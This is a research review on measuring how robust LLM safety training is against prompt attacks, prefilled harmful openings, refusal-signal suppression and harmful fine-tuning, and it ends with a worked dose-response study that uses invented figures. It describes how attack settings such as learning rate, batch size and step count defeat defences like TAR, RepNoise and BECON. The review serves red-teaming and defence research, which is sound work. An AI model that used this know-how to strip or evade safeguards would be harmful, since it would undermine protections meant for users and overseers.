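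Each fine-tuning step adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the attacker's harmful answers. The gradient (how steep the loss is at the current weights) and the curvature (how quickly that steepness changes) both affect how fast the loss falls.

Curvature differs by direction. Where the loss curves sharply, a large step overshoots, so the sharpest direction limits the learning rate. Progress along the flattest direction is then slow. The ratio of the sharpest curvature to the flattest is the condition number, κ. Earlier work on protecting models tried to make κ as large as possible, relying on a standard result for simple bowl-shaped losses:

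squared distance from the best weights after t steps ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × squared distance at the start

The right-hand side falls to a tenth of its starting value in about 22 steps when κ = 10 and about 2,300 steps when κ = 1,000.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le et al., 2026) points out that this is only an upper limit on the remaining distance, so the attacker may succeed much sooner. It also derives lower limits, which show that fine-tuning is reliably slow only if κ is large and the gradients on harmful data stay small.

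The number of training steps can depend on the starting weights, even when the curvature and initial loss are the same. Consider a model with two weights, x and y, and a loss of ½(1,000x² + y²), so the condition number κ is 1,000. Set the learning rate to 1/1,000. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the loss is 500 and the gradient is 1,000, and one step of gradient descent reduces the loss to zero. Starting from x = 0 and y = 31.6, the loss is again about 500, but the gradient is only 31.6, and reducing the loss by 90% takes about 1,150 steps.

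Their experiments fit this account. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful, after different kinds of protective training. With ordinary safety training, 23.9% of its answers to malicious prompts were harmful. Raising the condition number lowered this to 20.1%, shrinking the gradients lowered it to 10.4%, and doing both lowered it to 3.7%.

The theory is less reliable than the experiments. It assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that each step uses all the data, but neither is true of real fine-tuning. The attacks on open-weight models also used AdamW, a training algorithm that scales each weight's update according to the size of its recent gradients, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily produce a small step.

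The number of steps also depends on the starting probability of a harmful answer. In a toy model, suppose fine-tuning raises the log-odds of a harmful opening word at a rate proportional to 1 − p, where p is the word's current probability. Raising p to 50% then takes about 60% more steps from 0.001% than from 0.1%. A direct refusal test would need thousands of prompts to detect that hundredfold difference in starting probability. Counting fine-tuning steps can help test whether larger safety investments make real models harder to attack.

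### Learning rate, batch size and money

Nguyen and colleagues also simulated an attacker who fine-tunes only on harmful data. They compared their own method, BECON, with TAR and with RepNoise, an earlier defence that scrambles a model's internal representation of harmful material. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after different amounts of fine-tuning.

| Epochs | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
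|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

The ranking also depends on the threshold here. At 10%, BECON lasts longest, crossing between 10 and 20 epochs. At 20%, RepNoise outlasts it, crossing between 20 and 50. None of them crosses 60%, although each ends up giving harmful answers more than half the time. Nguyen and colleagues describe BECON as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it, which is the definition of weak resistance.

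The learning rate matters about as much as the number of steps. Five epochs at ten times the learning rate raised BECON's score from 1.0% to 47.9%, close to the 50.2% it reached after 50 epochs at the original rate. For RepNoise, the higher rate did more damage than the longer run (54.5% versus 43.4%). Researchers could therefore make a safeguard appear to last about ten times as long by choosing a low learning rate. Rosati and colleagues recommend testing a wide range, from rates too low for the model to learn anything to rates high enough to ruin it.

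Batch size determines how many passages the model processes in each step. Some of the 1,000-step attacks on TAR used batches of 32 and others used batches of 64, so the model processed either 32,000 or 64,000 passages in the same number of steps. Another benchmark, described below, runs 500 steps with batches of eight, which is 4,000 passages and at most about 8 million tokens. Step counts from different studies aren't comparable unless the batch size, text length and learning rate all match.

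An attacker is ultimately limited by money, and an attack costs the number of steps multiplied by the cost of each step. The Effective Altruism Forum post estimates that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200, or two cents a step. The model was relatively small, and the post says it is unaware of any rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with model size.

### A count belongs to a model and an attack

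The main objection to these measurements comes from *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in the same month as Nguyen and colleagues' analysis. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that defenders build their protection around one simulated attack and then test it against a very similar one. They took models already protected this way and changed one thing at a time: the attacker's data, the training method or the starting weights.

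Most of their experiments used image models. They measured how much the protection reduced an attacker's success at teaching the model to imitate an artist, compared with an unprotected model under the same attack. For two protection methods, the average reductions across five artists were 20% and 30% under the original attack. When the attacker used a learning rate ten times higher, they fell to 3% and 9%.

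Changing the starting point had a similar effect. Li and colleagues rescaled some of the weights so that the changes cancelled out and the model's outputs stayed identical. The average reductions fell to 8% and 10%. Two models can therefore behave identically on every prompt and still learn at different speeds. This fits the theory, because rescaling the weights changes the gradients and curvature.

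They also tested one protection method on three small language models. The protected models answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests after the original attack, but between 60% and 82% after the attacker adapted the wording of the training data to the protected model. However, the original attack was weak. At least one of the three models answered only about 6% even without protection, so the protection had little to prevent.

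The evidence for language models covers only one method and models of about 2 billion parameters or fewer, but it agrees with what Qi, Wei and colleagues found for TAR and RepNoise on larger models. They compare a sound claim about a safeguard to a burglar-resistant safe's rating, which certifies only that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) limits its claim to attackers with about 100 harmful examples and a single GPU, and excludes anyone who removes or replaces the protective component itself. This is a large exclusion, but stating it lets readers see exactly what the result covers.

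The objection is less damaging for a study that varies ordinary safety data, because that data isn't built around a simulated attack that the model could overfit to. But one fine-tuning recipe could still happen to suit the model at one dose better than at another, so researchers should run the same range of data sets, learning rates and training methods at every dose. The smallest number of steps at each dose is the best estimate of what a capable attacker would need, and the full results show whether the ranking of doses depends on the attack.

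### Seeds and test spacing

Even with identical settings, results vary with the random seed, which determines the order of the training data and other chance elements. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model several times, changing only the seed. The harm scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

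Purpose-built defences can vary far more. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, reports that the defence lasted three epochs with one seed but failed within one epoch with another at the same learning rate. With only one run per dose, researchers could easily rank the doses in the wrong order. Each dose also needs the same number of runs, because the smallest step count is likely to fall as researchers repeat an attack.

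A given variation moves the crossing further when the curve is flatter. In the invented example, the model with 500 safety examples gets worse by 2.5 percentage points per step between steps 30 and 40, so a difference of nine points between seeds would move its crossing by about four steps. The model with 8,000 examples gets worse by 0.8 points per step between steps 20 and 30, so the same difference would move a crossing there by about 11 steps. The step count is therefore least precise for models that weaken slowly, which are the ones a developer would most want to identify.

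Tests also have to be frequent enough to tell models apart. If the researchers in the example tested only every 50 steps, all three models would be past the 10% threshold at the first test and look equally weak. With tests every 10 steps, a count of 30 means only that the model crossed the threshold after step 20 and no later than step 30. Ordinary safety training may fail within 20 steps, so testing every 100 steps would not show when it failed.

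But frequent testing creates false crossings. Suppose a model's true rate of harmful answers stays at 8% and researchers test it with 100 new questions each time. Each test has an 18% chance of exceeding a 10% threshold. Over ten tests, the chance of at least one false crossing is about 86%. Counting a crossing only when two tests in a row exceed the threshold reduces this to 22%, and using more questions reduces it further.

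Harmfulness doesn't always rise steadily during fine-tuning. In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) tested 11 models every 100 steps during 500-step attacks and found that some partly recovered before getting worse again. They multiply safety by general ability at each test and calculate the area under the resulting curve, which uses every measurement and needs no threshold. But this area is harder to interpret than a number of steps, and it combines safety with general ability, which researchers may want to keep separate in a dose-response study.

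### Whether the tuned model can still do harm

A low harm score after fine-tuning can mean that the model still refuses, or that it can no longer write a sensible sentence. In Rosati and colleagues' demonstration, the protected model began with a clear refusal. By step 50 its answers were strings of disconnected words, and they were no better at step 75, when its harm score matched the original model's. The judge correctly rated these answers harmless, but the model could no longer write coherently, whether the content was harmful or not.

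TAR has the same problem. Even before an attack, the second released version got 4.8% on a set of school-level maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. In Dahlgren and Muhamed's tests, it had the highest safety score of the three protected Llama models but the lowest overall score of all 11 models. Its average safety of 0.917 means it answered only about 8% of the dangerous-knowledge questions correctly. Guessing would get about 25%, so it probably often failed to give a valid answer.

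Researchers disagree about whether a model's loss of ability after an attack counts against a safeguard. Dahlgren and Muhamed's measure penalizes it heavily. Tamirisa and colleagues consider it acceptable, since keeping the model useful is then the attacker's problem. They are right about harmful fine-tuning, because an attacker who ends up with a useless model has failed. But they acknowledge that ordinary users could ruin their own models if some dangerous material slipped into their training data. Damage that is present before any attack also affects everyone who uses the model.

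A study of ordinary safety data should therefore test general ability alongside harm, and use a judge that checks whether harmful answers are specific and convincing. If a model loses its general ability before it crosses the threshold, the learning rate was most likely too high. In *Representation Noising*, the highest rates ruined the model's writing. A competent attacker would lower the rate and start again, so researchers should do the same before concluding that the model resists harmful fine-tuning.

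## Which measures should a dose-response study use, and do they agree?

Attack attempts, prefilled tokens and fine-tuning steps are different kinds of pressure, and a model that withstands one doesn't always withstand the others. Models that are weak against one prompt attack are usually weak against other prompt attacks. The correlation between weakness to prompt attacks and weakness to attacks on the weights is lower, and for models trained to refuse, there is too little data to estimate how much lower. A dose-response study should therefore report each kind of resistance separately and prioritize the one that matches the threat being studied.

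### Models that look safe until someone applies pressure

Safety pretraining means filtering or rewriting the text a model first learns from, to make it safer before post-training. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) tested six variants of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, each trained on different data. One variant used unfiltered text, and another used only text that a classifier had rated safe. The other four used the safe text plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational ones, and three of those also had tags marking harmful text, examples of refusals, or both. The researchers gave each variant 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, then repeated the test while suppressing the internal signal that normally leads a model to refuse.

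The variant with rewritten passages but no tags or refusals declined more harmful prompts than any other before the suppression, but answered many of them afterwards. Refusal rates fell much less in the variants with tags or refusals, and changed least in the variant with both. Someone choosing by initial refusal rate alone would have picked a model whose safety was easy to remove.

The comparison used only 50 harmful prompts, so the margin of error on a refusal rate is up to 14 percentage points either way. The variants also differ in the kind of safety data they had, so the result isn't a dose-response curve. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is easy to neutralize, but none of their six variants had refusals without other safety data, and adding refusals to the rewritten passages made the model more robust. The suppression may also not work equally well on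 every model. It removed no refusals from Qwen3, which is outside the series, although earlier work had found the related Qwen2.5 highly susceptible.

In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch between how well a model learns to refuse and how robust its refusals are. They trained four versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests. While training three of them, they interfered with the model's internal activity to push it towards complying, using one kind of interference for the first, 64 varied kinds for the second and 512 for the third. The version trained without interference fitted its refusal data best, with the lowest training loss, but was the most vulnerable. The versions trained with 64 and 512 kinds were about equally robust, and much more robust than the other two.

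The lowest loss partly reflects an easier task, because refusing is easier to learn when nothing interferes. A low training loss, like a high refusal rate, is a result obtained with no pressure applied. One of the two vulnerability scores also used the same 512 kinds of interference that one version had trained on, but the other score, from the judge that Souly and colleagues designed, showed the same pattern.

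### How well one attack predicts another

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of attacks. They used eight methods to remove dangerous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model as each method ran, which made 65 models with one from another group. They attacked every model in 11 ways, five through the prompt and six through the weights or internal activity, and measured how much of the removed knowledge came back.

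Success rates for the five prompt attacks had pairwise correlations of 0.78 to 0.97, so a model that was weak against one was usually weak against the rest. The other six attacks correlated less with each other and with the prompt attacks. Three dimensions accounted for 89% of the variation across all 11 attacks, and the most important one mainly separated fine-tuning on biology text from the other attacks.

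Fine-tuning still gave a good upper limit on what prompt attacks could recover. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as a secret prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. A model that survives fine-tuning will therefore probably survive prompts. But a dose-response study needs to rank models. If fine-tuning breaks the model at every dose, the upper limit is still correct, but it doesn't show which dose makes the model harder to break with prompts.

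The 65 models also provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because most are snapshots of the same eight training runs. In addition, Che and colleagues had removed knowledge from these models rather than training them to refuse. They repeated the comparison on nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of them trained to refuse, and found no clear correlation between prompt attacks and attacks on the model itself. With nine models, however, even a correlation of 0.6 would not be statistically significant. In the same nine models, attacks on the model itself did correlate well with a commercial attack that works over several messages, so it is still unclear whether the measures agree for models trained to refuse.

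Different prompt attacks can also give different results. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four earlier training methods cut the average harm score (out of 100) under one automated search from 50 to between 4 and 7. Under an attack that hides requests in computer code, they cut it only from 23 to between 19 and 20.

Coalson and Hong ran a wider set of tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat and five versions of it with extra protective training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, except in the last column, which shows how often each version answered harmless prompts that sound alarming.

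| Protective training | Plain requests | Six prompt attacks, average | Random variations, up to 7,200 attempts | Refusal signal suppressed | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 1.0% | 14.2% | 98% | 65.0% | 72% |
| Recovery from harmful beginnings | 0% | 2.2% | 58% | 3.8% | 30% |
| Interference with the input (CAT) | 0% | 8.8% | 22% | 1.8% | 20% |
| Interference with internal activity (LAT) | 0% | 1.3% | 20% | 5.0% | 10% |
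| Random suppression of the refusal signal (DeepRefusal) | 0% | 1.9% | 24% | 1.8% | 60% |
| Several independent refusal signals | 0% | 1.0% | 14% | 0.8% | 46% |

All five protected versions tie on plain requests. Recovery training and DeepRefusal also look about equal under the six attacks, but with 7,200 attempts per request, 58% of requests succeed against recovery training and 24% against DeepRefusal. CAT does worse than recovery training on the six attacks but much better against repeated attempts. The figures for 7,200 attempts are all multiples of 2%, which fits a set of 50 requests. If so, the versions at 20%, 22% and 24% differ by only one or two requests, too few to rank those versions, but the gap between 58% and 22% is far too large to be chance.

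In at least one model, fine-tuning removed most of the protection against prefilling. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B on ordinary, harmless instructions. After fifty steps, its refusal rate following a 100-token harmful prefill fell from 90% to 10%. Recovery training had also given the model almost no protection against one of the prompt attacks, so its good prefilling curve was a poor guide to how well it would resist either fine-tuning or that attack.

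### One depth or several

These results could mean that depth is a single quantity that every test measures with some error, or that "depth" refers to several separate kinds of resistance in a model.

The best argument for a single quantity is that many attacks work in the same way. Coalson and Hong found that all six of their prompt attacks weakened the same internal refusal signal, by up to 83%. One attack succeeded 82% of the time against the recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B, but never when they restored the signal while the model was answering. When they instead made a random change of the same size, the attack still succeeded 80% of the time. If attacks work by weakening one signal, the strength of that signal should predict resistance to all of them.

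Separate resistances to different kinds of attack would better explain why some models withstand one kind but not another. For example, Coalson and Hong's Llama3-8B withstood nearly all prompt attacks but failed more than 80% of the time after a short prefill. Measurement error can't plausibly produce a gap that large.

Correlations across models could settle the matter if researchers allow for error. A noisy test can't correlate perfectly with anything, including itself. Its reliability is the correlation between two runs of the same test with fresh requests, and the standard correction is

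true correlation ≈ observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the two tests have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, we can expect to observe a correlation of at most about 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.7 would suggest that both tests measure nearly the same thing, while 0.3 would correspond to a true correlation of only 0.4. The invented figures below show what each interpretation predicts if every test has a reliability of 0.8.

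| Pair of results | One depth, measured with error | Separate resistances |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt attack, run twice | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two different prompt attacks | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| A prompt attack and prefilling | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| A prompt attack and fine-tuning | 0.8 | 0.1 |

This approach comes from psychology, where researchers check that two tests of the same trait agree more than tests of different traits do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied it to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Model rankings on different refusal benchmarks often agreed weakly, and some pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. Across benchmarks for refusal, reasoning and comprehension, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. Two measures of depth could therefore agree only because the same language model judged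 both, so at least one of them needs a second judge.

Two measures can also agree simply because both depend on dose. Suppose extra safety data improves resistance to prompts through one mechanism and resistance to fine-tuning through another. The two measures would still rise together across doses and correlate almost perfectly. Comparing models trained on the same dose with different random seeds removes this effect. If the models that resist prompts better also resist fine-tuning better, a common cause is more likely.

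A typical study is too small to show whether depth is one quantity or several. With five doses and five seeds, a within-dose correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.8. Until someone runs a much larger comparison, it is safer to report the measures separately. Averaging them may hide a study's main result if depth is several quantities, whereas reporting three measures of a single quantity just wastes some effort.

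### Matching the measure to the threat

Each measure represents a different attacker, so the choice depends on how people will be able to use the model.

| Measure | Attacker it represents | Access needed | Cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success at a stated budget | A chat user who rewords and retries | Permission to send many messages | High, with up to thousands of replies per request | An attack that suits some models better than others |
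| Prefilling depth curve | A user who controls how the answer starts | An open model, or an interface that accepts prefilled text | Low, with a few short continuations per request and length | The choice of prefilled text |
| Fine-tuning steps to a threshold | Someone who holds the weights | The weights, or a service that fine-tunes the model for customers | Low for one run, high for a proper search | The attacker's training settings |

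If people can reach a model only through a chat window, attack success matters most. Once a developer releases the weights, anyone can use all three kinds of pressure and will probably choose whichever takes the least compute. Che and colleagues counted between 1 and 16 forward and backward passes for a fine-tuning attack, and between 630 and 25,600 forward passes for automated prompt searches, depending on the method. Coalson and Hong estimate that their project used about 5,200 hours of GPU time, 80% of it to create attacks and 6% to train models.

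Fine-tuning takes many runs when researchers look for the attacker's best settings. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open models and tried 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model, for a total of 7,560 trials. For every model, including five with published defences, the search found at least one attack that raised the harm score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while the model kept at least 90% of its general ability.

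If a study can use only one measure and isn't about a particular attacker, prefilling is a sensible choice. It takes few resources and directly tests whether extra training changes more than the opening words. But it can't replace the other two measures, as the results for the recovery-trained Gemma show.

### A worked study

Suppose researchers want to know whether adding ordinary refusal examples makes a model harder to break. They train versions of a pretrained model on 0, 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 safety examples. From 250 up, each dose is four times the previous one, because earlier curves flattened anywhere from a few hundred examples to about 2,000, and equal steps would either miss the early rise or stop too soon. The zero dose confirms that the tests can detect harm when there is no safety training.

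Every version trains once on 40,000 examples. All versions share 24,000 general examples. The other 16,000 are that version's dose of safety examples, plus more general examples as filler. Without the filler, versions with higher doses would also train on more examples. Refusals tend to be short, so the filler should have short answers too, or the versions will train on different numbers of tokens. Each smaller dose is a random subset of the next larger one, which keeps the mix of topics and answer styles the same.

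The researchers repeat all of this with five random seeds, drawing new safety examples and a new training order each time, for 25 models in all.

The researchers next run a pilot, on spare models that don't count towards the results, to find pressures at which each version fails between about 20% and 80% of the time. A reply at a 20% or 80% failure rate gives 64% as much information as one at 50%, and a reply at 1% gives only 4%. The researchers need at least two pressures in the 20% to 80% range for each dose above zero.

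Hossain and colleagues' results show why a pilot is necessary. After a full-strength fine-tuning attack, models protected by either of two defences all had harm scores of at least 0.82, so the defences looked worthless. When the researchers limited the attack to 64 steps with 2% harmful data, a tuned version of one defence, Booster, lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the pretrained Llama-3-8B. Even one step can be too strong. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a single fine-tuning step recovered more than 25 percentage points of biology accuracy for six of the eight removal methods. An attack that is too strong after one step needs a lower learning rate or less harmful data.

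Suppose the pilot leads to these tests, using 200 harmful requests:

- An attacker model rewrites each request after every refusal, for up to 300 attempts, and the researchers report success at 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300.
- Harmful beginnings of 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 tokens, with three continuations for each request and length.
- Four fine-tuning recipes per model, with ten tests of 100 questions during each run and thresholds of 20% and 50% harmful answers.

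A study needs several continuations per prompt because replies to the same prompt vary widely. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that nearly one in five jailbreak prompts produced both the lowest and the highest possible harm scores across ten sampled replies.

The researchers write down the pressures, thresholds, judge and stopping rules before they test the 25 models. They also state the smallest effect that would matter, such as a 1.5-fold increase in the attempts needed for each fourfold increase in dose. For fine-tuning, they count only attacks that leave the model's general ability mostly intact. When Hossain and colleagues dropped that condition, one attack raised Qwen3-8B's harm score but cut its accuracy on a general knowledge test from 59% to 18%.

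### Giving no credit for refusing everything

A model that refuses every request would score very well on attack tests. In Coalson and Hong's table, the LAT version has the second-best result on the six prompt attacks, but it answers only 10% of the harmless prompts that sound alarming. Some of the apparent depth of its safety training may be a general reluctance to answer.

The researchers should therefore also send each version harmless requests, both plainly and in the same disguises as the harmful ones, since a model may learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. They can combine the two results by subtracting the log-odds of refusing harmless requests from the log-odds of refusing harmful ones at the same pressure. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones scores 4.6 − (−2.9) = 7.5, while one that refuses 99% of both scores zero.

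The study should also report refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately. Desai and colleagues found that models scoring higher on refusal tended to score worse on benchmarks of overcaution, and that predicting both kinds of result required more than one strength per model. A single combined number could stay flat because nothing changed, or because better resistance and more overcaution cancelled out.

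### Estimating the pressure that breaks half the requests

The main result for each version is its half-failure pressure, *H*, the amount of pressure at which half of the requests succeed. A common curve for this kind of data is

share broken at pressure x = 1 / (1 + (H / x)^b)

where *b* describes how steeply failures rise. When x equals H, the share is one half. Pharmacologists use the same curve to find the dose of a drug that affects half of patients. The estimate is in attempts for attacks, tokens for prefilling and steps for fine-tuning. For attempts, the fit should treat requests still unbroken after 300 as censored.

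Dose-response studies shouldn't subtract the compliance rate on direct requests from the rate under attack. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) measures prefilling as the compliance rate with a prefill minus the rate without one, which isolates the effect of the attack when models start from similar refusal rates. This measure would mislead in a study that includes a zero dose, meaning a version with no safety training. Suppose the untrained version complies with 70% of plain requests and 95% after a prefill, while a trained version complies with 0.5% and 60.5%. The differences are 25 and 60 points, so the untrained version would look more than twice as resistant.

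Here are invented results for the attack, with b = 1.

| Safety examples | Plain requests refused | Broken within 10 attempts | Broken within 100 attempts | Attempts to break half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 96% | 99.6% | fewer than 1 |
| 250 | 98.5% | 67% | 95% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 40% | 87% | 15 |
| 4,000 | 99.5% | 18% | 69% | 45 |
| 16,000 | 99.5% | 7% | 43% | 135 |

The direct refusal rate stays the same from 1,000 examples upwards. But the number of attempts needed to break half the requests, *H*, triples with every fourfold increase in dose, so it is nine times as high at 16,000 examples as at 1,000. Suppose *H* typically varies by about a third between seeds at the same dose. With five seeds and 200 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the threefold increase would run from about 2.4 to 3.8.

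These results would take about 320,000 replies across the 25 models, far below the maximum of 1.5 million, because the attacker stops at the first success. People would need to check about 4,500 apparent successes, plus any false alarms. The prefilling test would take 90,000 short continuations, and the fine-tuning test would take 100 training runs and 100,000 replies.

Now suppose that safety data beyond the first 1,000 examples added nothing. The direct refusal rates would be the same as in the table, but the attempts needed to break half the requests might be 5, 15, 14 and 16 for the four doses above zero. From 1,000 examples on, each fourfold increase in dose would multiply the attempts needed by an estimated 1.03, with an interval from about 0.8 to 1.3. Because the whole interval is below 1.5, the researchers could conclude that any benefit against this attacker is smaller than the one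 they had said would matter. If the interval ran from 0.6 to 1.8, the result would be inconclusive and they would have to train more seeds.

The measures could also disagree. The number of attempts needed to break the model might triple with each fourfold increase in dose, while the half-failure pressure stayed at about 4 tokens for prefilling and 12 steps for fine-tuning. The extra data would make the model harder to break for people who can only send it messages, but wouldn't protect it against anyone who can write the start of its answers or retrain it. A developer who offers the model only through a chat window might reasonably pay for the larger dose, but one who plans to release the weights would gain little from it.
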